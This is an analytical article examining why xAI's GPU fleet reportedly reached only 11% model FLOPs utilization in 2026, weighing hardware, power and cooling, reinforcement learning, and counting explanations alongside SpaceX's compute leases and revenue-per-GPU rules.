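Newer machines have not eliminated the problem. Reflection's goodput on 6,144 GB300s in 2026 was 77%, lower than Meta's on nearly three times as many H100s, although Reflection's reached 92% by the end. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) lists GB200 unreliability and backplane downtime among its main subjects. The backplane is the set of cables that links the 72 GPUs in a rack, so a fault there can affect many GPUs at once, whereas a fault in an H100 server would normally affect eight. xAI had started 220,000 GPUs in such racks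 between October 2025 and April 2026, and the newest 110,000 had been running for at most three months when Nicolls wrote.

Early failures like these could have lowered xAI's goodput well below Meta's. But they would affect the 11% figure only if xAI counted the time its runs were stopped.

### Power and cooling in Memphis

The Information has published the most direct evidence that xAI's sites were unreliable. Before SpaceX's share sale in June, Wayt and Pau reported in *xAI's Fast, Cheap Data Center Build-Out Has Hidden Costs* that xAI's temporary power and cooling equipment had caused reliability problems, which they presented as a result of building quickly and cheaply.

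Four people told The Information that some of the data centres had run for months without backup cooling or power. Two people linked engineering and stability problems to Musk's decision to replace several of the executives in charge of the data centres. Drecksler (2026) credits the report, *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out*, to Grace Kay, and IT之家 published a Chinese summary on 1 September, *消息称SpaceX数据中心出现工程、稳定性问题，马斯克调整建设团队* (2026).

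News of the replacements came out at the end of August, and The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion* followed in September. 杨 summarises that article in Chinese in *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*. The replacements had begun by late June, when Wesley Salandro, who had been in charge of producing SpaceX's Falcon and Dragon rockets, took over from Dan Rowland, who left soon afterwards. Jake Palmer left in late July, according to Drecksler, less than four months after Nicolls had put him in charge of physical infrastructure. The heads of data centre security, purchasing and finance also left that summer.

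The September report contains the only published statement that breakdowns interrupted xAI's training. Soon after the data centres opened, frequent power failures made researchers pause projects for hours and lose some training progress. The first two data centres had only a fraction of the backup equipment that large cloud companies install, so a single fault could stop a whole cluster. Staff had also been free to buy much of the equipment themselves, and 杨 reports that the resulting variety of specifications made the sites less stable. This variety has little to do with GPU types, and Mirae's analysis does not cover it.

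The timing fits fairly well. The period soon after Colossus 2 opened ran from the autumn of 2025 into the spring of 2026, which includes the weeks before the memo. The same period for Colossus 1 was in 2024, which would make the outages there irrelevant, but the summary does not date them.

Outages of a few hours would still not be enough to explain the low MFU. A site that lost three hours every day would lose an eighth of its time, plus whatever work it had to repeat. Outages alone would cut MFU from 40% to 11% only if the site were down for more than 17 hours a day, and xAI could hardly have hidden that from its users or investors.

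Weak cooling can also slow training without causing an outage. A GPU that gets too hot slows down, and in a synchronised run it slows all the others. A site with little spare cooling capacity could therefore lose speed on every hot afternoon while all its machines seemed to be working. This would lower MFU even if xAI excluded the time its runs were stopped. However, none of these reports mentions overheated chips at Colossus, and the relevant weeks were in March and April, before the Memphis summer.

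Power swings are better documented. Malik (2026), in *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, interviewed more than three dozen power experts for Bloomberg, and almost all of them described physical strain on equipment at AI sites. One told her gas turbines at Colossus had developed cracks. That claim comes from a single unnamed person, but it fits the power swings that had led xAI to install batteries at Colossus 1.

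Malik also says that some operators keep a site's power demand level by having GPUs do meaningless arithmetic when they would otherwise be waiting. This arithmetic does not contribute to training or raise MFU. Malik does not report that xAI did this.

xAI was not the only developer with such trouble. A person who finances data centres told Malik that some of them were up and running only about 80% of the time. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, went offline for days at a time because of faults in power and cooling equipment. If rivals with similar faults achieved normal training speeds, then power and cooling can explain only part of xAI's 11%, but OpenAI has published no figure for comparison.

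The most visible failure came on 3 September 2026, five months after the memo, when an outage at a Memphis data centre took Grok offline for three and a half hours. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that the company apologised to users and to the "compute partners" who rent its machines. According to 杨, construction work had accidentally affected a power line. The outage supports the reports of thin backup systems, but it lasted only about 0.5% of a month.

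Salandro's team has since begun to install more backup power and cooling, test sites more fully before they open, rely less on temporary equipment, and redesign parts of some existing sites. These changes are expensive for a company that had advertised its building speed to investors, so the faults were probably serious. But by then Anthropic and Google were paying for reliable machines, so SpaceX had a strong commercial reason to prevent outages even if they had done little harm to its own training.

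### Several faults at once

Hardware problems look like a more convincing explanation when combined. Suppose slower chips slow a run by 10%, waiting for another site adds one second to every three seconds of work, and the machines are available 80% of the time. Output would fall to 54% of the original (0.9 × 0.75 × 0.8). An MFU of 40% would drop to about 22%, which is still twice what xAI reportedly got.

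The same losses would cut the steady 21% MFU that Reflection reached on GB300s to 11%. Moderate hardware faults can therefore explain xAI's figure if its training ran at about half the usual speed even when everything worked. A fall from 40% to 11% would take a far more severe fault, such as a badly overloaded link between xAI's sites. Ludlow's sources describe trouble of that kind, but they do not say how severe it was or link it to the weeks that the 11% figure covers.

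## The case that the figure reflects workload and counting

The 40% and 11% figures may not measure the same thing, though the software and hardware explanations are both meant to account for the gap between them. The 40% is typical of single large pre-training runs. If xAI's 11% covers all its chips and every kind of job, its training may have run at about half the speed of its rivals' rather than a quarter.

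### One run or the whole fleet

Suppose that in March 2026 xAI assigned 60% of its computing capacity to training, that its runs had a goodput of 85% (the share of time that produces lasting progress), and that their MFU was 22%. Across the whole fleet, that gives:

0.60 × 0.85 × 0.22 = 0.112, or about 11%

xAI has published none of these values, but all of them are realistic. The newest cluster at Colossus 2, with 110,000 GB300s, made up a third of the peak speed of the machines running in early April. If xAI was still testing that cluster and used a tenth of its other capacity to answer Grok's users, 60% was left for training. A goodput of 85% is between Reflection's 77% and the 90% or more that Meta reported for Llama 3. An MFU of 22% is slightly better than Reflection's steady 21% on GB300s.

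The next table compares this imaginary xAI with a rival whose runs reach 40% and which loses as much to unassigned chips and interruptions.

| What the figure includes | xAI in this example | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Runs while they are going smoothly | 22% | 40% |
| The same runs, with interruptions | 19% | 34% |
| The whole fleet | 11% | 20% |

Comparing 11% with 40% may mean comparing xAI's bottom row with the rival's top row. That would make xAI look 3.6 times worse, when the real difference in this example is a factor of 1.8.

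Mujtaba's headline probably makes this mistake. It compares xAI's 11% with the 43% to 46% that Meta and Google "squeeze out" of their fleets, but those numbers match published results for single models, not fleets. Meta reported 43% for Llama 3 on 8,192 GPUs, and Google reported 46% for PaLM in 2022.

Real averages over many jobs are much lower. Nvidia (2026) measured 54.8 million GPU-hours, about what xAI's 500,000 GPUs could run in four and a half days. General language-model training averaged 17.2% of peak speed, while the best-tuned runs reached 30% to 40%. Nvidia took these figures from activity counters on the chips, which also count recomputed work, so the MFU was probably a little lower. The average also excludes chips that had no job, so a company that matched it with only 60% of its chips in training would average about 10% of peak speed across all its chips.

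If xAI read such counters on all its chips, the chips running inference for Grok's users would have lowered the average even while busy, because Nvidia expects inference to score lower than training.

Some chips may also have been idle. Within a few weeks in spring 2026, xAI agreed to supply computing capacity to Cursor and Anthropic. In *Elon Musk's xAI Is Becoming a Cloud Firm*, Peers gave the simplest explanation, which was that Grok had too few users for xAI to need all the capacity it had built. This fits a low fleet-wide figure, but the deals came after the memo and do not show how many chips were idle in March.

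The Information's wording also suggests that the 11% describes the whole fleet. Palazzolo gives the figure right after the count of 500,000 GPUs, as a measure of how much computing power xAI can get "out of those chips". But she calls it MFU, which engineers normally calculate for a single training run.

*xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* reports that some teams reran finished tests. Doing so keeps more chips busy but does not raise the MFU of a pre-training run. If this happened at xAI, its managers were watching some measure of overall use, though it may not have been the number in the memo.

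Small experiments are unlikely to have lowered the average much. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports that half the jobs on a university cluster of 319 GPUs kept less than 5% of the chips' processors busy on average, but this figure counts jobs, and a small job takes up little of a large cluster. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster used only for developing language models, which is closer to xAI's situation. Jobs on one or two servers had median GPU utilization of about 20%, compared with 98% for jobs on 17 to 32 servers. GPU utilization is the share of time a GPU was busy, so it is much higher than MFU. Two groups of small jobs took up only 1.8% and 4.6% of the GPU time. Even if such jobs did no useful arithmetic, they would lower an average of 22% only to about 21%.

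### Why generating text uses so little arithmetic

Reinforcement learning could lower utilization far more, because the model has to generate attempts at each task before it can learn from them. It generates one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory and perform about two operations with each.

An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. At two bytes per parameter, that is 1.675 trillion parameters, enough for 3.35 trillion operations. The chip's 16-bit peak is 989 trillion per second, so when it writes a single answer it uses:

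3.35 trillion ÷ 989 trillion = 0.34% of its peak

A larger model doesn't change this percentage, because the parameter reads and the arithmetic grow together. Engineers can raise the percentage by having the GPU generate many answers at once, because each parameter it reads is then used for one token of every answer.

| Answers written at once | Highest possible share of peak |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
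| 16 | 5% |
| 64 | 22% |
| 128 | 43% |
| 295 | 100% |

Updating the model avoids this problem because the complete answers already exist by then, which lets the GPU process thousands of tokens each time it reads a parameter.

Long answers make generation less efficient than the table suggests. To generate each token, the GPU rereads the attention data it has stored for every earlier token in the answer. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes, and stores a third of a megabyte per token. A 16,000-token answer then has about 5.3 gigabytes of stored data. When the GPUs generate 64 such answers at once, they read nearly 480 gigabytes instead of 140 to add one token to each, and the highest possible share of peak falls from 22% to about 6%.

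A larger batch would help only a little, because each answer adds its own stored data. In this example the share could never pass 9%, however many answers the GPUs generated at once. Some newer models store much less data per token, which raises the limit.

*BroRL* (2025) compared generating 16 and 512 answers per task on the same hardware. With 16, the GPUs often waited for memory. With 512, their speed depended more on arithmetic, and the share of answers useful for training rose from 41% to 62%. xAI could therefore have made its reinforcement learning more efficient by generating more answers per task, if it had enough memory.

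Even a large batch shrinks as the short answers finish. In a typical setup that *Beat the long tail* (2025) examined, the number of answers still in progress fell sharply after about 100 tokens. A few long answers then keep many GPUs waiting, or running with a batch too small to use them well. *RollPacker* (2025) recorded how busy the GPUs' processors were while a 14-billion-parameter model generated text. Activity peaked at nearly 80% at the start.

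Adding GPUs shortens a job but lowers utilization. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports that doubling the GPUs for generation made the whole job only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. A company with spare chips might accept the lower utilization because its researchers get their results sooner.

GPUs can also sit idle when a model is trained to use tools. *JigsawRL* (2026) describes them waiting while a program runs on CPUs or a remote service responds. Teaching a model to write code involves such waits, because the code has to be run to check whether it works.

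Idle time is not always the main loss. *TIDE* (2026) found that uneven answer lengths wasted only 8.4% of the GPU-hours in one reinforcement learning job on H200s. In a job like that, most of the unused arithmetic capacity comes from GPUs that are busy reading memory.

### How the count changes the result

Generation takes at least half the time in most published measurements of reinforcement learning. *History Rhymes* (2025) gives the highest figures, 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model with answers limited to 16,000 tokens. The share passed 95% when the limit rose to 32,000. *RollPacker* and *EfficientRollout* (2026) both report about 70%. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) measured 49% for ordinary answers and 58% for longer ones.

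These shares allow a rough estimate of utilization. According to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on it. Suppose the same GPUs alternate between generation and training updates, the updates run at an MFU of 40%, and the model trains on every token it generates. If generation takes 70% of the time, the updates contribute 0.3 × 40%, or 12% of peak over the whole job. Generation adds a third of that, or 4%, for a total of 16%.

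| Share of time spent generating | MFU of updates alone | Updates, over all the time | Updates and generation, over all the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 27% |
| 70% | 40% | 12% | 16% |
| 80% | 40% | 8% | 11% |
| 90% | 40% | 4% | 5% |

A company could therefore run its updates as fast as a good pre-training run and still get 11% from its reinforcement learning.

Engineers count MFU in different ways. *Planner-R1* (2025) explains that verl, a popular program for reinforcement learning, reports MFU for the updates alone, as in the second column. *ThunderSync* (2026) uses a method closest to the third column. It includes the time the training GPUs spend waiting for new answers, but leaves out the arithmetic of generation and the GPUs that perform it. If generation takes 80% of the time, a job that scores 40% by the first method scores 8% by the second.

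xAI's method matters for this reason. If it averaged the numbers its training software reported for updates, reinforcement learning would hardly lower the result. If it divided all useful arithmetic by the peak speed of all the chips for the whole period, reinforcement learning could account for most of the gap.

### How much reinforcement learning xAI did

xAI used a lot of it in 2025. When the company released Grok 4 that July, it said it had spent ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning as for Grok 3, according to The Information. Its launch presentation put pre-training for the two models at the same level, so reinforcement learning accounted for the growth.

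Epoch AI estimates that all of Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours, which would occupy 200,000 H100s for about 51 days. But Epoch had to assume how much xAI had scaled up training since Grok 3, so the estimate is not independent evidence of how xAI divided its time.

A statement about computing power can also leave out how long the chips were occupied. If xAI counted arithmetic operations, and its reinforcement learning ran at 11% while pre-training ran at 40%, reinforcement learning would have taken nearly four times as many GPU-hours as pre-training for the same number of operations.

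Another company, Reflection, used more than twice as much GPU time for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks, or roughly 294,000 GPU-days. Pre-training used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or about 135,000 GPU-days.

Suppose xAI divided its time in the same way. If its pre-training and its updates both ran at 20%, and generation took 70% of the time in reinforcement learning, that stage would have an overall MFU of 8%. The average for both stages would be:

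(2/3 × 8%) + (1/3 × 20%) = 12%

This is very close to 11%, even with no idle chips. But the explanation requires xAI to have been doing a great deal of reinforcement learning in the weeks before the memo, and there is no public record of that. In a May filing, SpaceX described Grok 5 as being in training at Colossus 2 without naming the stage. If most of xAI's chips were pre-training Grok 5 in March, this explanation is much weaker.

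### Research in bursts

Palazzolo attributed low utilization to researchers using GPUs in bursts. A team might run a large job for three days, then study the results for two. If the GPUs sit idle for those two days, they are in use 60% of the time, and runs with an MFU of 20% produce only 12% of what the chips could deliver over the five days.

Pauses between jobs can explain the 11% only if xAI counted that time, because a pause after a run has ended cannot lower that run's MFU. Either the figure covered more than individual runs, or Palazzolo gave a general reason for poor GPU use that did not apply to xAI's number.

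The pauses can greatly lower average utilization when each researcher has a separate machine. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) describes academic GPU use as intensive during training and close to zero between experiments, and gives an expected average utilization below 30% without shared scheduling. That is an expectation for universities, not a measurement. An AI company would normally give one team's idle GPUs to another, and with dozens of teams, the busy and quiet periods should largely cancel out.

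Idle gaps between jobs cancel out less well when a few jobs need most of the fleet. Suppose a run needs 100,000 GPUs at once, and the jobs already on them finish at random times over six hours. If the scheduler holds each free GPU until the last one is ready, the average wait is three hours. Starting such a run every two days would waste about 6% of those GPUs' time. Longer gaps are possible if researchers keep a large group of GPUs reserved while they look for a fault, but xAI has not published its scheduling records.

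### What the objections establish

Nicolls presumably knew how xAI had calculated its figures, and he still called the training performance "embarrassingly low". His judgment is good evidence of a real problem. "Training performance" would also be an odd name for a number that included the chips serving Grok.

But his words do not establish that the training code was slow. Leaving 40% of an expensive fleet out of training would also be embarrassing. The compute team he seems to have been addressing would be responsible for assigning jobs to those machines, and could have made quick progress within two months by filling them. Nicolls came from satellite internet, so he may have compared xAI with the 40% often quoted in the industry without asking whether that figure covered the same kinds of work.

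The rival researcher who called 11% "appallingly low" had more relevant experience, but presumably knew only the number and what Palazzolo said about it. The researcher compared it with 40%, which suggests they were judging ordinary training runs, and for those the criticism is fair. If the figure covered everything on xAI's chips, a better comparison is Nvidia's average of 17.2% for many kinds of language-model training. xAI's figure was about two thirds of that, which is poor but hardly appalling.

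xAI's rivals also do reinforcement learning, and their researchers also pause between experiments. Reinforcement learning and pauses therefore cannot explain why xAI would do worse than its competitors on the same measure, unless xAI had much more of them or managed them badly. But nobody has published a fleet-wide figure for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that includes all their reinforcement learning. Such a figure would probably be well below 40%, so the difference between them and xAI could be much smaller than it appears.

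xAI's decision to replace its training software is the hardest evidence to reconcile with this explanation. Musk promised faster "large training runs", and a new program for those runs would not reduce idle chips or pauses between experiments. gentic.news' *xAI Drops JAX, Builds Custom C Training Framework After <10% MFU*, an AI-written article based on a SemiAnalysis post, adds that Nvidia's JAX team had prioritized xAI for two years. If that is accurate, Nvidia's engineers had been working on the speed of xAI's training long before Nicolls arrived.

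However, the runs could be slow even if the count is also broad. In the worked example, xAI's runs reach only 22%, so it would still have good reason to rewrite its software if it wanted to match its rivals.

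## What happened between the memo and December 2026

Nicolls's two months ended in early June 2026, and it is still not publicly known whether xAI met the goal. On SpaceX's first earnings call as a public company, on 4 August, executives gave no utilization figure in their remarks or answers to analysts. When Musk mentioned computing efficiency on the call, he meant how well the company installs new machines. News reports on the next quarter's results, in October, gave revenue and profit but no measure of how well the chips were working, and 11% is still the figure people quote.

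This silence is weak evidence of failure. A company that had doubled its training speed would normally want investors to know. But SpaceX had never confirmed the 11%, and announcing a rise to 22% would have confirmed it and shown that xAI was still well short of the 40% that people expect.

### How the figure could have improved

xAI's new training software probably contributed little by the deadline, because Musk described its first version as only almost finished in late May. Any large improvement by early June must have come mainly from the old software, the network or the way xAI assigned its chips.

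The last of these could have raised the figure without making any training run faster. Take the earlier example of a fleet-wide 11%, with 60% of peak speed assigned to training, a goodput of 85% and an MFU of 22%. The fleet's peak speed in April was equal to about 832,000 H100s, so training would have used the equivalent of 499,000. In May xAI leased out Colossus 1, which was equal to 276,000. If it moved all its training to the remaining 556,000, the share assigned to training would rise to 90%:

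0.90 × 0.85 × 0.22 = 0.168, or about 17%

By this measure, xAI could have reported a significant improvement within two months simply because it had fewer chips of its own to use. If the 11% was instead the MFU of individual runs, the lease would have raised it only if those runs had been using Colossus 1.

### Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

xAI released Grok 4.5 in July and Grok 4.6 on 12 August. Musk told investors that Grok 4.5 was a "huge improvement", and Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said that customers' use of Grok, measured in tokens, had tripled after the release. The newer model did well in tests. According to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), it scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks in fields such as science, coding and finance. That was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6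 Sol and one point behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Four months after Nicolls wrote that xAI was "clearly behind", the gap on this index had almost closed. But around 15 August, a few days after Grok 4.6 came out, Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind", according to a report by The Information summarised in *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026).

Good models do not show that xAI had fixed its training, because efficiency leaves no trace in a finished model. What a model can do depends on how much arithmetic went into training it, on the data and on the methods. The amount of arithmetic is:

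Total arithmetic = number of GPUs × peak speed × MFU × time

A company can make up for a low MFU by using more GPUs or training for longer. The next table uses the earlier example of a model with 300 billion active parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens. It assumes GB300s with a 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP per second each, and no interruptions.

| GPUs | MFU | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
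| 110,000 | 11% | 21 days |
| 110,000 | 22% | 10 days |
| 220,000 | 11% | 10 days |
| 110,000 | 40% | 6 days |
| 440,000 | 11% | 5 days |

All five runs produce the same model. Colossus 2 grew from 220,000 GPUs in April to at least 440,000 by mid-June, so xAI could have trained about twice as fast that summer without changing its software. Outsiders could calculate Grok 4.5's MFU only if xAI published the model's active parameter count, the number of training tokens, the number and type of GPUs, and the length of the run.

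The short gap between the releases of Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 isn't good evidence of fast training either. SiliconANGLE reports that xAI trained Grok 4.6 for longer than Grok 4.5, with a new set of AI-generated data meant to improve its reasoning. xAI then fine-tuned it on sample questions and answers, partly with the help of Grok 4.5, and finished with reinforcement learning. If this longer process ended only a month after Grok 4.5 came out, the work on the two models probably overlapped, or Grok 4.6 started from an existing model, and neither would require fast training.

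Grok 5 was slower to arrive. It was already in training on 20 May, and on 4 August Musk expected to release it before the end of the year. He planned to include all the data SpaceX had ever produced. Low utilization would make for a long run, but there were probably other causes as well. In the 76 days between those two dates, 220,000 Blackwell chips at an MFU of 11% could have trained the model in the table seven times. Either Grok 5 is much larger than that model, or xAI spent much of the time on something other than one continuous run.

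### The leases

xAI's first large agreement that spring was with Cursor. In April SpaceX announced a partnership that gave it an option to buy the company, and xAI agreed to supply Cursor with computing capacity. SpaceX announced in June that it would go ahead with the purchase, and closed it in August for $60 billion. Pearl connects the deal to xAI's weakness in coding, citing a Bloomberg report that even xAI's own staff often used Anthropic's Claude for that work.

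On 6 May Anthropic announced its lease of Colossus 1. *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* (Ji) reports that Anthropic expected to have the capacity within the month and would use it to raise the usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool. Serving Claude Code is mostly inference, which a mixture of chips hampers much less than it hampers training. Anthropic's willingness to rent the site therefore does not show that xAI could have trained a large model well there.

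Within weeks, Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, announced that the deal would extend to Colossus 2, according to Verdict's *Anthropic secures SpaceX deal*. In the passage Willison quotes from SpaceX's 20 May filing, Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at both complexes, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026. Either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

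Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) added up the payments for the full three years, but SpaceX could not count on receiving that much. In June Musk described the deal on X as a 180-day lease that either side could then cancel with 90 days' notice. According to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, he wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term because it "might need the compute back". If neither company could give notice before the 180 days were up, the lease would last at least nine months. That would bring in about $11 billion at the full fee, a quarter of the three-year total.

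SpaceX reported that its new cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion in the second quarter. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* found that one unnamed customer accounted for 19.5% of the company's revenue that quarter, which would be about $1.5 billion. That customer was almost certainly Anthropic, and it paid nearly all of the $1.6 billion.

Google followed in June with a contract for about 110,000 GPUs. In July SpaceX signed further agreements worth $6.7 billion over six months, starting in October. The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reports that SpaceX also held talks with Microsoft over the summer, and that Musk was reluctant to enter the business at first.

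By November the amounts were much larger. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month, two and a half times the amount in the May filing, once SpaceX had delivered its full order, which was due in December. Google was paying roughly $800 million a month. Anthropic is unlikely to have ordered so much more if it had found the machines unusable.

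Reflection also rents capacity from SpaceX, according to *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, an October Reuters report published by KSL. Reflection's Beam model is the closest published comparison for xAI's 11%. If Reflection trained it at Colossus 2, a steady MFU of 21% there would suggest that the site's hardware was not what held xAI back. But Reuters does not identify the rented machines or say when the rental began.

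### Third-quarter results

The leases turned SpaceX's AI business into its largest source of revenue. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the AI segment took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter, up from $2.56 billion in the second. Starlink and SpaceX's other communications services brought in $5.25 billion. SpaceX as a whole earned a net profit of $4.4 billion, after a loss of $541 million the quarter before.

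Leasing was also more profitable than the rest of the AI segment. The segment's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, rose from 56.8% to 64.6%. Huxiu's *SpaceX三季度营收145.8亿美元超预期，AI算力租赁收入占比首次过半* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese firm Dolphin Research, attributes the rise to computing rentals making up a larger share of revenue.

SpaceX's AI segment made up 52% of revenue, but the segment includes Grok, the social network X and, from mid-August, Cursor, as well as chip rentals. Faisal and *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026) both overstate the share from chip rentals by putting it at more than half of revenue.

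In the second quarter, the segment earned a little under $1 billion from everything except the new cloud agreements. Dolphin Research expects Cursor to bring in $6 billion to $8 billion a year, so six weeks of Cursor revenue would add at least $700 million. If the older businesses did not shrink, a rough estimate is that leasing alone brought in at most $5.9 billion in the third quarter, or 40% of SpaceX's revenue.

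### Could xAI not use the machines, or did renting pay better?

Journalists and analysts have explained the leases in two main ways. One is that xAI rented out machines it could not use well. Bloomberg's account of slow links and mixed chips at Colossus 1 supports this, and Constantin took it to mean that xAI had no surplus capacity.

A less technical explanation is that SpaceX has capacity to rent because Grok has not impressed customers. Cory Johnson, a market strategist at Epistrophy Capital Research, makes this argument in Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026). If he is right, xAI could have had no better use for its machines than renting them out, even if they worked well.

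The other explanation is that customers were willing to pay more than xAI could earn from the same chips. Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's finance chief, told investors in August that new spending on computing was paying for itself in less than a year and that the economics were improving with each agreement.

Johnsen's claim is roughly consistent with Google's contract. Google pays SpaceX $800 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, or about $87,000 per GPU per year. Epoch AI estimated the capital cost of Colossus 2 in April at $18.6 billion, or about $85,000 for each of its 220,000 GPUs. If the GPUs Google rents cost about the same, SpaceX would recover their cost in roughly a year, before paying for electricity and staff.

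xAI's own products could not match that. Dolphin Research estimated in October that, by the end of the year, SpaceX's five largest computing customers would be paying at a rate of $54.5 billion a year, compared with $8 billion from Grok. In November Osmonbekov (2026), in *Grok Bot is growing fast*, reported that Musk had called the costs of Grok Bot "unsustainably high" compared with its revenue, although it had reached 800,000 paid weekly users.

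SpaceX told investors in its May filing that it could use its computers for its own AI while giving outside customers access to some of the capacity. The short notice period lets SpaceX take machines back if it needs them for Grok, or charge more if prices rise. It also lets customers leave when prices fall, and Dolphin Research treats the short contracts as the main reason to value the business cautiously.

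The technical explanation fits the first lease best. A month after Nicolls complained about training performance, xAI gave up the whole of its oldest site, which also had the most mixed chips. But technical problems don't explain why Anthropic also got part of Colossus 2, where all the chips were Blackwells and xAI was training Grok 5, or why SpaceX later built capacity that it meant to rent out from the start. When an analyst asked on the August call how much of the 2027 expansion SpaceX would have to keep for training Grok, Musk guessed about 10%.

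Even a tenth of SpaceX's capacity could give training 1 gigawatt by the end of 2027, as much as all the company's data centres had when Nicolls wrote his memo. Musk expected SpaceX to have closer to 10 gigawatts than 5 by then.

The two explanations are also connected. Suppose Anthropic could train at an MFU of 40% on machines where xAI managed 11%. Each chip-hour would give Anthropic 3.6 times as much training, so it could afford to pay far more for that hour than it was worth to xAI. Low efficiency would then be one reason leasing paid better, though not necessarily the main one. Musk told investors that demand for AI computing was growing by 200% a year, while the supply of memory chips, which he considered the main bottleneck, was growing by about 20%. In a shortage like that, even an efficient developer might prefer to rent out some of its machines.

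The profits quoted in August also can't fully explain what happened in May. Musk was reluctant at first and wanted to be able to take Colossus 1 back, which suggests he saw the Anthropic deal as a temporary use for spare machines. Leasing became a business of its own later, after the prices turned out to be so good.

### Musk's rules for using GPUs

The New York Times reported on 23 November that Musk had warned his engineers in August about wasting the GPUs that xAI kept. Udinmwen's headline calls such waste a firing offence. Engineers had to justify their GPU use every week, and Musk told them that the measure that counted was "revenue per GPU".

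According to Faisal, the newspaper's account came from three people familiar with the matter. Musk told staff that the money each chip earned mattered more than its benchmark scores, and that AI companies unable to cover the cost of their chips could go bankrupt or end up renting them out. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) reports that he also renamed the engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete". The name sounds like an admission that xAI leased out its machines because it had failed to compete using them, but given his remark about chip costs, it could equally be a taunt to make engineers work harder.

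The August warning suggests that Musk still saw waste two months after Nicolls's deadline, but it doesn't show that training was still slow. An engineer can waste GPUs by reserving them and leaving them idle, by running an experiment nobody needs or by using badly written code, and only bad code lowers a run's MFU. Waste had also become more expensive. In March, before the large leases, SpaceX would have lost no rent on idle GPUs. At Google's price, it loses about $10 an hour on each one, or $2.4 million a day on 10,000.

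A weekly review is a reasonable way to find chips that have no useful job. It is much less likely to find slow code, because a team can give a good reason for a training run that uses its chips inefficiently. It could also encourage more of the pointless reruns reported in the spring, since engineers who fear for their jobs have more reason to keep their chips looking busy.

Musk also sidelined some of the company's own projects, including its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, according to Udinmwen. A company that judges products by revenue per GPU would naturally sideline one with many users who pay little or nothing, even if its software were fast.

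### How revenue per GPU differs from MFU

Revenue per GPU is a company's revenue in a given period divided by the number of GPUs it has. A company can raise either this figure or its MFU while the other stays the same or falls.

The next table compares what one GPU could earn in an hour from rent and from Grok. The rent is Google's price, and the Grok income uses Grok 4.6's standard price of $6 per million output tokens. The two speeds are invented, and the table leaves out what customers pay for input.

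| What the GPU does for an hour | Revenue in that hour |
|---|---|
| Google rents it, whatever Google does with it | $10 |
| It trains the next Grok at an MFU of 11% | nothing yet |
| It trains the next Grok at an MFU of 40% | nothing yet |
| It writes 200 paid tokens per second for Grok's customers | $4.32 |
| It writes 1,000 paid tokens per second | $21.60 |

A leased GPU earns the same rent no matter how efficiently the customer uses it. To earn as much running Grok, it would have to generate about 460 paid tokens per second around the clock. Faster inference software would help only if customers bought the extra tokens.

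Training looks worst in the table because it costs money now and earns money later, if the model sells. A manager who looked only at this quarter's revenue per GPU would stop training and lease every chip, leaving the company with no new model to sell the following year. Johnson similarly says that for SpaceX, renting out computers is good in the short run but a worse business over time than owning a great language model.

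Revenue per GPU also depends on the market. If a glut of chips halved rents, SpaceX's figure would fall even though its machines ran as before. MFU would not change. It is the better measure for the engineers who write the training software, because they can improve their code but can't influence what Google pays for a GPU.

The rental price makes it easier to put a dollar figure on a low MFU. On 110,000 GB300s, the training run in the earlier example takes 21 days at an MFU of 11% and uses about 55 million GPU-hours. At $10 per GPU-hour, SpaceX gives up about $545 million in rent. At an MFU of 40%, the same run takes less than six days, and the lost rent falls to $150 million.
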